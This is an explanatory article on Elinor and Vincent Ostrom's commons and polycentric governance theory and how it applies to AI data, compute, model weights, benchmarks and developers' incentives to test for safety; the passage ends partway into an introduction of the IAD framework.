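# Polycentric governance and Ostrom's institutional analysis applied to AI

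## How shared resources are governed without a single ruler

Polycentric governance is governance by several formally independent decision-making centres that take one another into account. The idea comes from the American political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two co-authors, who applied it to city government in 1961. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague, spent decades studying how villagers, fishers and farmers manage shared resources without handing them to the state or dividing them into private plots. She shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for that work. Since about 2019, scholars have used both Ostroms' ideas to describe and judge the governance of artificial intelligence, where companies, governments and international bodies all make rules and none has authority over all the others.

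### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods into four kinds using two properties. A good is excludable if its provider can easily keep people from using it, and subtractable if one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Each use leaves less for others | Each use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people out is cheap | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a residents-only beach, until it gets crowded |
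| Keeping people out is costly | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: scientific knowledge |

The 1961 essay, which also appears in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), uses beaches as an example. Some towns near New York City admitted only their own residents to their beaches, and those residents' taxes presumably paid for the upkeep.

A good can move from one cell to another when technology changes. In *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues note that keeping other people's cattle off rangeland was very expensive until barbed wire made it feasible. They also point out that people can overuse a common-pool resource by putting things in as well as by taking things out. Farmers can overuse a river by drawing too much water from it, and factories can overuse it by dumping too much waste into it. In both cases, users also face free-riding: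 people benefit from the work of maintaining the resource and enforcing its rules even if they do none of it.

People often confuse a common-pool resource, which is a type of resource, with open access, which is a lack of enforced rules about who may use a resource. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) lists open access as one of four arrangements for a common-pool resource, along with ownership by a group, by individuals or firms, and by a government. Many governments, particularly in developing countries, made this mistake when they took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries in the belief that nobody was managing them. They set aside the existing local rules and then lacked the staff to patrol what they now owned, so the takeovers often created open access.

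Much of the theory behind such policies came from the biologist Garrett Hardin. He argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it, because each herder gets the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. He saw state control and private ownership as the two ways to prevent this.

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) argue in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* that Hardin overlooked another solution, self-government by the users, and wrongly assumed that users could not change their own situation. Modellers had usually represented his argument as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would gain if nobody cheated. Hardin's prediction holds when people play such a game once and cannot talk, but it need not hold when they can talk or when they play repeatedly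 with no fixed last round, which is closer to the situation of families who have grazed the same hillside for generations.

Ostrom and colleagues also cite the anthropologist David Sneath's comparison of grassland in one ecological zone across three countries. Russia had imposed state collectives with permanent settlements, and about three-quarters of its pasture in that zone had degraded. In China, which had collectivised the land and later divided it among households, the figure was over a third. In Mongolia, where herders had kept their group property and seasonal movements, it was about a tenth. The comparison cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effect of moving the herds, but it counts against the view that group ownership must be worse than state or household ownership.

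### Cows in Törbel

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people in the canton of Valais, is the first case in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Ostrom drew on the work of the anthropologist Robert Netting, who had village documents going back to 1224. For centuries the villagers have owned their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately and held the high summer pastures, forests and waste land in common. In February 1483 they signed articles founding an association to regulate the common land. Buying a plot in Törbel did not give an outsider a right to the common pasture, and the existing villagers decided whom to admit.

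The grazing rule, which dates from 1517, barred any citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed during the winter. Villagers grew their winter hay on private land, so the amount a family could grow limited its use of the shared pasture. Nobody had to work out each year how much grazing the mountain could support. The rule was also easy to check. Herdsmen looked after the whole village's cows together, and they already had to count the animals at the start of the season because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the quota and kept half of the fine.

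All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes. The cattle owners meet every year to discuss rules and elect officials. They usually owe labour or fees in proportion to the cattle they send to graze, for jobs such as mending paths and rebuilding corrals after avalanches. Netting found the winter rule still in force in the 1970s, and the land had stayed productive throughout. Late marriage and emigration helped by limiting pressure on the land until the nineteenth century. Netting warned against treating Törbel as a typical Swiss alpine village. Elsewhere in the Alps, farmers divide grazing by the amount of meadow each owns, by shares in a cooperative, or equally.

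### The eight design principles

Ostrom set Törbel beside mountain commons in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, all of them long-lived, and looked for what they had in common. It was not the rules. In Alicante irrigators bought water at a Sunday morning auction, because a dam let them know how much there was to sell; in Valencia, which had no such storage, farmers took water in a fixed order. The likeness lay at a more general level, and Ostrom stated it as eight design principles, the last of which applies to resources that form part of a larger system:

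1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: limits on use suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Collective choice: most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
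6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: people make rules, monitor, enforce and settle disputes in several layers, with smaller bodies inside larger ones.

Ostrom thought the linked principles on monitoring and sanctions were the surprising part of her findings. Theorists had assumed that users would not police one another, because whoever does it bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit. She replied that well-made rules can reduce that burden to almost nothing. A farmer waiting for his turn at the water is already standing near the gate, so he will notice if his neighbour runs over time.

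Monitoring also benefits the users who do it. According to Ostrom, most users will follow a rule as long as most others do, and nobody wants to be the only one limiting their use. Users who check on their neighbours therefore learn whether it is still safe to comply. This also explains why small fines can work. A first offender who gets caught learns that other cheats are likely to be caught too, which is a reason to start complying again, whereas a heavy fine on someone having a bad year may only cause resentment. Penalties for persistent offenders can rise as far as banishment.

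Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative" and declined to claim that they were necessary for success. She had found them by reading case studies. Her colleagues' bibliography of such studies was approaching 5,000 entries, and her team selected a much smaller set to code. They used a forerunner of the institutional analysis and development (IAD) framework, her scheme for breaking a governance situation down into actors, rules, conditions and outcomes. The eight principles came from cases that had lasted, in places where users had considerable freedom to write their own rules and a long time to correct their mistakes. A designer can learn from a principle such as fit with local conditions what to look at, but not which rule to write, because a rule that fits one place, like Törbel's winter rule, would be useless to a fishing village.

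### Conditions that make self-governance easier

The design principles describe institutions. How hard it is to build such institutions depends on the setting, and Dietz, Ostrom and Stern name five conditions under which people find it easier:

- Monitoring is cheap: people can observe the resource and its use, and can verify and understand the information, at fairly low cost.
- Rates of change are moderate, in the resource, the number of users, the technology, and economic and social conditions.
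- Social ties are dense: people often meet face to face and know one another through many connections, which builds trust and makes cheating harder to hide.
- Keeping outsiders out is cheap. Newcomers add to the pressure on the resource and often do not understand the rules.
- Users support effective monitoring and enforcement.

Few settings meet all five conditions, they add, and they treat the list partly as goals for institutions. Whether a setting meets the conditions depends partly on physics and biology. Trees are easier to monitor than fish, and lakes are easier than rivers. It also depends on how people make the rules, as two fisheries in Maine illustrate. Officials governed the inshore fishery for cod and similar fish from above, using models that the fishers did not believe, and compliance was poor. Lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's lobster rules and largely followed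 them. Lobster landings then soared while the other catch shrank, although the three authors doubt that the rules caused the sharp rise after 1986. They credit the rules only with preventing the lobster fishery's destruction.

In their account, local institutions have sustained resources for centuries when communities were stable and outside forces did not interfere. These institutions often fail under rapid change, because a rule written for one technology or market no longer fits when the next arrives.

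Scale is another difficulty, because the principles have firm support for local resources but, as of 2003, had been tested much less at regional and global scales. Dietz and colleagues cited one clear global success, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, after which atmospheric concentrations of the main ozone-depleting gases stopped rising. International efforts on greenhouse gases had not yet made any difference. For large-scale problems, Dietz and colleagues put most weight on institutions in many overlapping layers, on structured discussion among scientists, users and the interested public, and on a mix of markets, state authority and community rules. They favored a mix partly because people who are good at evading one kind of rule have more trouble evading several kinds at once.

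### How well the principles have held up

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) is the fullest test so far, in a single review, of Ostrom's design principles for natural resources. It covers 91 studies, published after Ostrom's book, that bear directly or indirectly on the principles. Two coders rated each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the review used the lower rating when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so the sceptics argued mostly from theory rather than field evidence.

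The more informative part of the review covers 77 cases, each a place where one or more communities managed a resource. For each case, the reviewers recorded whether management had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the original author didn't say or was unclear. They split three of the principles in two because each combined two claims. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and management succeeded, or if it was absent and management failed.

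| Principle | Successes with the feature | Failures with the feature | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1B. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2B. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
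| 4A. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it, and the link with success was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but nesting. Still, the differences between rows are large. Having monitors at all is a much weaker sign of success than having monitors who answer to the users. Ten of the failed communities had monitors, but only one had monitors who were accountable in this way. The right to organise and nested layers look more like background conditions, because most of the failed communities had them, as did most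 of the successful ones.

The numbers warrant caution. Many of the original studies did not cover some of the principles, so a few rows rest on fewer than 40 cases. The reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and drew partly on its library of commons research, though they tried to guard against bias by following each author's conclusions when these differed from the reviewers' own impressions. A correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause. In a statistical study of 95 community forests in India, which Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without. The researchers attributed this to villagers hiring guards when their forest is already in trouble.

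The theoretical critics also had reasonable objections. Most often, they argued that the boundary principle was too rigid for groups such as herders in the African Sahel, who share overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed. Others worried that collective choice could exist only on paper, as when powerful locals or outside officials run a village assembly. A smaller group argued that close-knit communities can do without sanctions, citing villagers in Zimbabwe who would rather spend their time reaching agreement than punishing one another. Most of these objections concern how loosely to read a principle, and several critics of the boundary principle said explicitly that they were not defending open access.

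The reviewers proposed a modest rewording. They split three of the principles into pairs and kept the other five, according to *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*, a post on the Resilience Alliance's site. Ostrom recommended the review in a 2011 talk.

### Many centres, one system

Törbel's association is part of a village, which is part of a canton, which is part of the Swiss federation. The principle of nested enterprises covers these layers. Polycentricity is a broader idea because its decision-making centres need not form a hierarchy. It began in a dispute about American cities.

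A metropolitan area in the United States contains many municipalities, counties and special-purpose districts. Reformers of the 1950s saw this as duplication and chaos, and wanted to merge them into one large government. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) called such a government "Gargantua" and argued that people should study how the existing arrangement worked before judging it pathological. They observed that some public services, such as playgrounds, matter to a neighbourhood, while others, such as national defence, matter to a whole country. The authority that pays for a service also doesn't have to produce it. A town can hire a private firm or another public agency to spray against mosquitoes.

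Vincent Ostrom's 1991 reprint defines "polycentric" as having "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Whether those centres form a system must be established case by case. It depends on how far they take account of one another, whether by competing, by making contracts and working together, or by using some mechanism to settle their conflicts. Fifty independent towns do not form a system if each ignores the effects of its sewage on the next town downstream. The more general term is "fragmentation", which describes a patchwork of bodies on one issue that differ in scope, membership and rules, whether or not they adjust to one another.

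The definition at first covered only governments. About a decade later, Vincent Ostrom recalled in *Polycentricity* that he and his co-authors had used "political" to mean "governmental". He later extended the idea to private as well as public affairs, and Elinor Ostrom applied it to climate policy in 2010.

Elinor Ostrom's own research began in the early 1960s with a study of how water users in part of Los Angeles set up a series of public enterprises to stop seawater from seeping into their groundwater. A fellow student, Louis Weschler, studied the neighbouring basin, where people had chosen different institutions for much the same problem. Both arrangements worked, and when William Blomquist went back in the 1980s, he found the institutions still running and the basins in better physical condition.

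Such parallel experiments are a large part of the case for having many centres. Ostrom and colleagues say that trial and error by separate groups greatly lowers the chance of a disastrous mistake with all of a region's resources at once, though they concede that it does not lower the chance of a mistake with any one resource. The argument assumes that mistakes stay local, so that a bad rule in one valley does not harm the next valley's pasture. It is much weaker where one group's error can ruin the resource for everyone.

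In international relations, an international regime is the body of rules and organisations that states have built up around an issue. Scholars call a set of three or more partly overlapping regimes on the same issue a regime complex. A regime complex is polycentric in Vincent Ostrom's sense only to the extent that its regimes adjust to one another.

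## Which parts of AI are shared resources

Ostrom's design principles concern shared resources, so whether they apply to AI depends first on what people in AI share. Developers need data, computing power and ways to test their models. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. These resources belong in different cells of the grid of goods, so the term "AI commons" does not fit them all. A resource can also change cells when its owner handles it differently.

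| Resource | Is it cheap to keep people out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the open web | No | No | Public good |
| A dataset behind a licence | Yes | No | Club good |
| Time on a computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Weights on the developer's own servers | Yes | No | Club good |
| Weights published for download | No | No | Public good |
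| A published testing method | No | No | Public good |
| A published set of test questions | No | Yes, once developers train on it | Common-pool resource |

When one team uses an hour of chip time, no other team can use that hour, and the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once. Computing power is therefore a private good. This holds even when scientists share a public supercomputer, because common ownership changes the rules but does not make the machine harder to withhold. Whether a developer can withhold a model's weights depends on how it releases the model. It can refuse customers if it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells answers, but it cannot recall the copies once it publishes an open-weight model.

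Only the last row is a common-pool resource in the strict sense. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If a developer trains a model on the questions and answers, either deliberately or because its software collected them with the rest of the web, a high score no longer shows what the model can do. The benchmark then becomes less useful to everyone who relied on it for comparisons, and nobody can easily keep a published benchmark out of other people's training data.

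### Knowledge as a commons

In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) use the same grid to classify useful knowledge as a public good, like sunsets, and libraries as a common-pool resource, like irrigation systems. They still call knowledge a commons because they define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, situations in which people acting in their own interest leave the group worse off. In their view, all commons are used jointly, but only some can be depleted.

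*A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2005), a draft chapter, divides knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. Nobody can use up an idea. Artifacts, such as books and databases, express ideas; two people cannot easily read one printed book at the same time, but many can read the same file. Facilities, such as libraries and computer networks, store the artifacts and have physical limits. This division works well for AI. A training technique is an idea, a file of weights is an artifact, and a data centre is a facility. A thousand people can hold copies of the same weights without interfering with one another, but they compete for the chips to run them.

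Copying does not use up knowledge, but people can still lose access to it. When libraries bought printed journals, they held many separate copies, so the loss of one did little harm. A licensed digital journal stays with its publisher, who can withdraw it from every reader at once. Hess and Ostrom's book calls such restrictions enclosure, after the fencing of common fields in Europe. The legal scholar Michael Heller described a related danger in biomedical research, where so many people hold patents that useful discoveries may go unused. Hardin's pasture had the opposite problem, overuse. Open access can ruin a pasture, but it makes most knowledge more valuable.

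Hess and Ostrom (2003) point out in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that good rules and the work of enforcing them are themselves public goods. A community can therefore have too little rule-making and enforcement even when the resource it governs cannot run out.

The economist Rufus Pollock accepts the comparison with natural commons but thinks it hides the main difference. He stresses in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that seas and land are subtractable and knowledge is not. Madison, Strandburg and Frischmann (2019), in *Knowledge commons*, use the term for a way of governing knowledge rather than for a type of good. This resolves the dispute over the word, but Pollock's point still holds because managers of a resource that cannot run out face different problems from managers of a fishery. Hess and Ostrom described the eight principles as findings about small, homogeneous systems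 and left it to further research whether they apply to something as large and complex as knowledge.

### Five layers and eight functions

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Garrido-Merchán divides the resources behind AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The knowledge layer includes benchmarks, documentation standards and open software, and the energy layer includes water for cooling. He crosses these layers with Ostrom's eight design principles, which he uses as governance functions, to make a grid of 40 cells. An institution belongs on the grid if it pools at least one layer under rules that a defined community makes for itself, instead of leaving the decisions to an owner or a state. Most institutions occupy several cells, and he identifies ten recurring types.

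| Type of institution | Layers it pools | Principles he rates as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | Boundaries, conflict resolution, right to organise |
| Data cooperative | Data | Fit, collective choice, right to organise |
| Open dataset | Data, knowledge | Boundaries, fit, nesting |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Data | Boundaries, collective choice |
| Federated learning consortium | Data, computing | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring |
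| Public computing pool | Computing, energy | Monitoring, right to organise, nesting |
| Open-weight collaboration | Computing, models, knowledge | Boundaries, collective choice, monitoring |
| Open-source software and shared documentation | Knowledge | Fit, monitoring, nesting |
| Energy cooperative or carbon-aware scheme | Energy, computing | Fit, collective choice |
| Public AI | All five | Collective choice, right to organise, nesting |

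In a data trust, people hand control over their data to a trustee who must by law act in their interest. In a data cooperative, the members own and run the pooled data. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, an Indigenous people decides collectively who may use data about it. Members of a federated learning consortium, such as a group of hospitals, train a model together without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the weights, which a coordinator averages.

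The maturity matrix scores every cell of the grid on a four-point scale from nascent to mature. Data is the most evenly developed layer, because trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous communities already have legal or customary forms for governing it. Monitoring is strong for computing power, which is easy to measure, and for models, where developers can publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, training data and known limits. The energy layer and graduated sanctions are the weakest parts of the grid, and no type in the table is strong on sanctions. For example, if a hospital sends corrupted changes to a federated consortium, the other members can expel it but have few milder penalties.

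Garrido-Merchán rightly calls the matrix a map, not a measurement. The scores are one author's reading of published work. Cox and colleagues compared successful and failed institutions for natural resources, but these scores are not based on such a comparison. A high score therefore means that an institutional form exists and is well developed, but doesn't show whether it leads to better results.

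A speech dataset and an image dataset show how much governance can vary within the best-scoring layer. Volunteers record sentences for Common Voice, a multilingual speech dataset, and agree to put the recordings in the public domain. LAION-5B, a dataset of image-text pairs, is also open, but it had no procedures for settling the disputes it raised about consent, origin and harmful content. In Ostrom's terms, Common Voice is closer to a governed commons and LAION-5B is closer to open access.

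He also concludes that AI commons last when they pool several layers, since each layer supplies what the others lack. For example, a group that publishes weights but borrows its chips needs the chip owner's consent to train a successor. The reasoning is plausible, but open-source software has one of the longest records of any type in the table, and it pools only the knowledge layer. Many of the types that span several layers are less than ten years old, whereas the institutions Ostrom studied had lasted for generations.

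### Does use leave less in every layer?

Garrido-Merchán argues that every layer of AI is subtractable in some respect that matters for governance, even where copying is free. He defines a resource as subtractable if uncontrolled use or insufficient upkeep degrades it. Including upkeep makes this definition too broad. A lighthouse also decays without upkeep, yet economists have long used it as an example of a public good because one ship's use of the light takes nothing from the next ship. The need for upkeep gives people a reason to free-ride, but overuse is a separate problem that arises only when use itself does the damage.

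Energy and computing power pass the stricter test for a shared resource, which is that one party's use leaves less for others. Part of the knowledge layer also passes, since training on a benchmark spoils it for others. Open software does not pass, because although an unmaintained program decays, more downloads don't make it decay faster.

For data, he points to the labour of cleaning, documenting and hosting a collection, which is again mostly upkeep. Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, have a better argument for depletion. A chatbot trained on a newspaper's articles can answer readers' questions, so fewer readers visit the newspaper's site and its advertising income falls. The old articles remain, but the newspaper has less reason and money to produce new ones. If many developers do the same, they reduce the supply of good text that they all need.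 The size of this effect is still an empirical question.

Makridis and Ammons propose to record the ownership of each piece of content as a non-fungible token, an entry on a shared digital ledger that nobody can secretly alter. Developers could then buy licences automatically, and writers would receive royalties. This would make text less of a public good and more of a club good, which Hess and Ostrom would recognise as a form of enclosure, though one that pays writers. A ledger entry shows who owns an article but does not stop anyone from copying it, and Makridis and Ammons name enforcement as a major gap.

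The claim is weakest for models. Garrido-Merchán says that weights are subtractable because the developer decides how to release them, and that openness about how a model was made is scarce. Both points matter for governance, but a resource is subtractable only if one person's use leaves less for others, and downloading weights leaves them intact for everyone else. A developer that withholds its weights is controlling access to them, and information about training data is scarce because developers disclose too little of it.

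These distinctions affect which design principles are useful. Downloading a model does not wear it out, so a download limit based on Törbel's winter rule would not conserve anything. The reason to restrict who may have a model's weights must be the harm that users might do with them. Rules about contributing, monitoring and settling disputes are still useful, because someone has to build and maintain the resource.

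### BLOOM and a guide for data commons

Garrido-Merchán's main example of an open-weight collaboration is BigScience, a research workshop that ran for about a year from 2021. Its members built BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, using computing time granted to them on a French public supercomputer. They published the weights under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone use the model but forbids a list of harmful uses. Garrido-Merchán rates the project strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring, three of Ostrom's eight design principles. He gives only brief reasons, and readers must judge from the project's design how well it meets the other five.

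The boundaries around BLOOM were clear during the workshop that built it. Contributors joined to do a definite task and helped decide how to do it. Hess and Ostrom list several rights that people can hold in a digital resource, among them the rights to contribute, extract, manage and exclude. Workshop members held all four over BLOOM. Publication gave everyone the right to extract, because anyone could then download the model, including people who had contributed nothing and had never had a say in its rules. It also ended the right to exclude in practice.

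The same division applies to monitoring. Researchers openly estimated the carbon emissions of BLOOM's training at about 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the electricity used directly by the final training run, or about 50.5 tonnes including equipment manufacture and operating overheads. Nobody can monitor a stranger's use of a copy on a private computer in the same way. Sanctions are weaker still. The licence gives its holders grounds to complain about a forbidden use, but it doesn't set penalties that start small and increase, and Garrido-Merchán himself treats its enforceability as an open question. A dispute with a user abroad would probably end up in court, which is expensive and far from home.

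The principle of fit applies only loosely, because BLOOM needs no limits on use to prevent wear, and it benefits contributors and non-contributors alike. Garrido-Merchán presents the licence as a way of turning users into contributors, but the licence mainly restricts what they do with the model and does not require them to share their improvements. The project did well on the right to organise, because a public body supplied the computing time without taking over the decisions. Its place in a larger system was less secure, because its members could not grant themselves computing time for a second model.

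BigScience was a governed commons for the people who made BLOOM, and it produced a public good for everyone else. The makers could rely on most of Ostrom's principles while they worked together, but on few of them after the weights were released.

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the eight principles into questions for groups that want to keep governing what they share. The Mozilla Foundation published the guide as a work in progress and invited comments. Its advice to write rules for more than the data is useful because a group that collects speech recordings also has to manage volunteers' time, donated money and an online forum, each of which can cause its own disputes.

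The translation changes some of the principles. Monitoring now covers whether the data are accurate and complete, as well as who uses them. Sanctions should take account of intent and harm. Members should decide in advance which conflicts they will settle themselves and which they will take to court. Under Ostrom's seventh principle, governments should respect the users' right to make rules, whereas Ruhaak and colleagues advise a data commons to check how far its own decisions comply with data-protection law. Nesting becomes partly about interoperability, the ability of one data commons to work with another. These changes are sensible, but a reworded principle is a new hypothesis, so the evidence from forests and fisheries does not carry over to it directly.

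### What frontier developers share

In BigScience and the data commons, people choose to pool something. Companies that train the most capable models compete with one another and generally keep their weights and computing power to themselves, but they all draw on the outside world's capacity to absorb risk. For example, a new model might help attackers find flaws in software, and security teams can repair only so many flaws in a month. They may cope with one such model but not with four released at the same time.

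This capacity fits the definition of a common-pool resource quite well. Each risky release leaves less of it for the next, and a developer needs nobody's permission to use it up. Overusing it is like polluting a river. A villager who overgrazed the meadow at Törbel had to graze his own cows there the next summer, whereas a developer may bear only a small part of the damage it causes. Whether developers have any reason to govern themselves depends on how much of that damage they bear.

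Suppose five developers can each skip a safety test before releasing a model. The time saved is worth 10 to a developer that skips. Each skip also reduces every developer's payoff by *d*, including that of the one that skipped, because an accident may turn customers against AI products in general or lead governments to restrict the whole industry. A developer that skips therefore gains 10 − *d*, whatever the others do. If all five skip, each ends with 10 − 5*d*, and if nobody skips, each ends with 0.

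| Cost to every developer of each skip (*d*) | What one developer gains by skipping | What each ends with if all five skip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | −10 |
| 12 | −2 | −50 |

When *d* is 4, the developers face the same problem as Hardin's herders. Each gains 6 by skipping the test, but if they all skip it, each ends at −10. They would all benefit from an agreement to test, and Ostrom's work on monitoring and sanctions is directly relevant to maintaining one. When *d* is 12, they need no agreement, because a developer that skips the test makes itself worse off.

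With *d* at 1, all five developers skip testing and each ends 5 ahead, so they have no shared problem. Suppose that people outside the industry also lose 30 each time a developer skips. Outsiders then lose 150 in total, while the developers together gain 25. Even if the developers trusted one another completely and watched one another closely, they would have no reason of their own to test. Self-governance among them can help only when *d* lies between 2 and 10, because below 2 they profit even if everyone skips, and above 10 each of them will test anyway.

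The value of *d* depends partly on law. If courts made developers pay for more of the damage they cause to outsiders, a developer would gain less by skipping tests. If developers had to share the cost of accidents through a common insurance fund, each would have a reason to care about the others' tests. Outside rules can therefore create the conditions for the industry to govern itself.

An agreement can be worth making even if some developers don't join. When *d* is 4 and three developers test while two skip, each of the three ends at −8, which is better than the −10 each would get if all five skipped. If only two test, each of them ends at −12, so a pact of two is not worth making. But the two developers outside a pact of three each end at +2, better than the members, which gives every member a reason to hope that somebody else will do the testing. When *d* is 2.4, a pact benefits its members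 only if all five developers join.

### When the least careful developer decides the outcome

In the example, every skip does the same damage. Sometimes the outcome depends mostly on the least careful participant, which economists call a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer described it in 1983 with an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own land. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so a citizen gains nothing by building higher than that. Hirshleifer found that people come closer to contributing enough in such cases than they do with ordinary public goods, because nobody can neglect his own wall and stay dry behind the others.

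Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to world affairs and uses the eradication of smallpox as a leading example. As long as the virus circulated in one country, all the others had to keep vaccinating, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Helping the weakest participant can therefore work better than punishing it, if it wants to succeed and lacks only the means.

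Risks from AI developers can follow a similar pattern. In a hypothetical example, if five developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. If one of them runs a 20% risk instead, the chance rises to about 23%. Even if the other four cut their own risks to zero, the total would fall only to 20%. If the careless developer cut its risk to 1%, the total would return to about 4.9%.

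The risk of a disaster depends on the number of developers as well as on how careless each one is. Fifty developers that each run a 1% risk have a combined risk of nearly 40%, so a rise in the number of capable developers can undo an improvement in each one's standards. The case for parallel experiments is much weaker here because it assumes that mistakes stay local, whereas each additional centre adds another possible source of disaster.

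Hirshleifer's reason for optimism also applies only in part. The citizen with the lowest wall is flooded along with everyone else, and so has a reason to raise it. A careless AI developer might lose little compared with the public, or might think the profit is worth the risk. Barrett's remedy has the same limit, since other developers can share safety methods with a competitor that lacks them, but this doesn't help if the competitor doesn't want to use them.

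### An earlier model of cooperation in AI

The idea of an AI commons appeared in game theory some years before Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) examines when people would follow voluntary ethics guidelines for AI research. A survey had already found 84 documents with such principles, and the usual guidelines included no means of enforcement.

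The model has 100 researchers in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with 1 unit, and those who follow the norm give up a share *c* of it. The group succeeds if enough members follow the norm. Otherwise, every member loses a fraction *m* with probability *r*, so the expected loss is *r* times *m*.

| | Enough members follow the norm | Too few do |
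|---|---|---|
| A member who follows it | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
| A member who ignores it | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

Within any one group, members who ignore the norm always do better than those who follow it, by *c*. A member gains from following only when their own choice brings the group up to the threshold. Suppose that following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 0.1 and that the group's failure lowers it by 0.4, which are again invented figures. Following is then the better choice if the member's chance of being decisive is above one in four. In a group of five that needs three followers, where each of the others is as likely to follow as not, that chance is 37.5%. In a group of 20 that needs ten, it is under 18%, so the same person does better by ignoring the norm.

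In a weakest-link problem, the threshold is the whole group. If all five members must follow the norm, and each of the other four is as likely to follow it as not, the fifth member's choice affects the outcome only about 6% of the time. Following the norm becomes worthwhile when each of the others is at least about 71% likely to follow it. High thresholds therefore require a good deal of trust, or monitoring in its place.

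In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, behaviour spreads by imitation. At each step, one researcher compares results with another chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that researcher if they have done better. Occasionally, a researcher changes behaviour at random. Under many settings, two outcomes were stable, one in which nobody followed the norm and one in which followers and non-followers coexisted. Cooperation was more likely to succeed when it required little sacrifice, when people expected a large loss from failure, when groups were small and when the threshold was low, though it could fail even when the sacrifice was small.

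LaCroix and Mohseni therefore advised keeping the cost of compliance low, beginning with small groups that join voluntarily, estimating the risks accurately, and avoiding many demands in one agreement. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, was then drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states. They suggested that the recommendation start with a few modest aims and leave each state to work out the details. They presented their results as hypotheses for others to test against evidence, and they assumed that people who say they will cooperate do so.

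The advice to begin with small groups assumes that one group's failure doesn't harm the others, which suits research ethics better than frontier risk. In the model, a group that falls short loses only its own resources, so a careful laboratory is safe whatever other laboratories do. If one group's failure could ruin all the others, the whole population would in effect be a single group of 100, and the model implies that cooperation would then be much harder. The expected loss also counts only what the members themselves stand to lose. A group whose mistakes fall mainly on outsiders therefore has a small *rm*, and it will ignore the norm for the same reason that the five developers skip their tests when *d* is 1.

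## A release decision taken apart with the IAD framework

In the example, each of the five developers could test or skip testing, each knew the payoffs, and nobody else took part in the decision. In a real industry, people have arranged who may choose, what they may choose and what they lose by each choice, and people can change those arrangements. Elinor Ostrom's institutional analysis and development (IAD) framework is a method for finding the arrangements and tracing how they affect the result.

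### From conditions to outcomes

An analyst starts with three outside conditions: the resource, the community and the rules-in-use. At Törbel, the resource is a mountain pasture where grass grows back at a certain rate, and the community is a village whose families have known one another for generations. The rules-in-use are the rules people actually follow, written or not, and a newcomer often has to learn them by watching.

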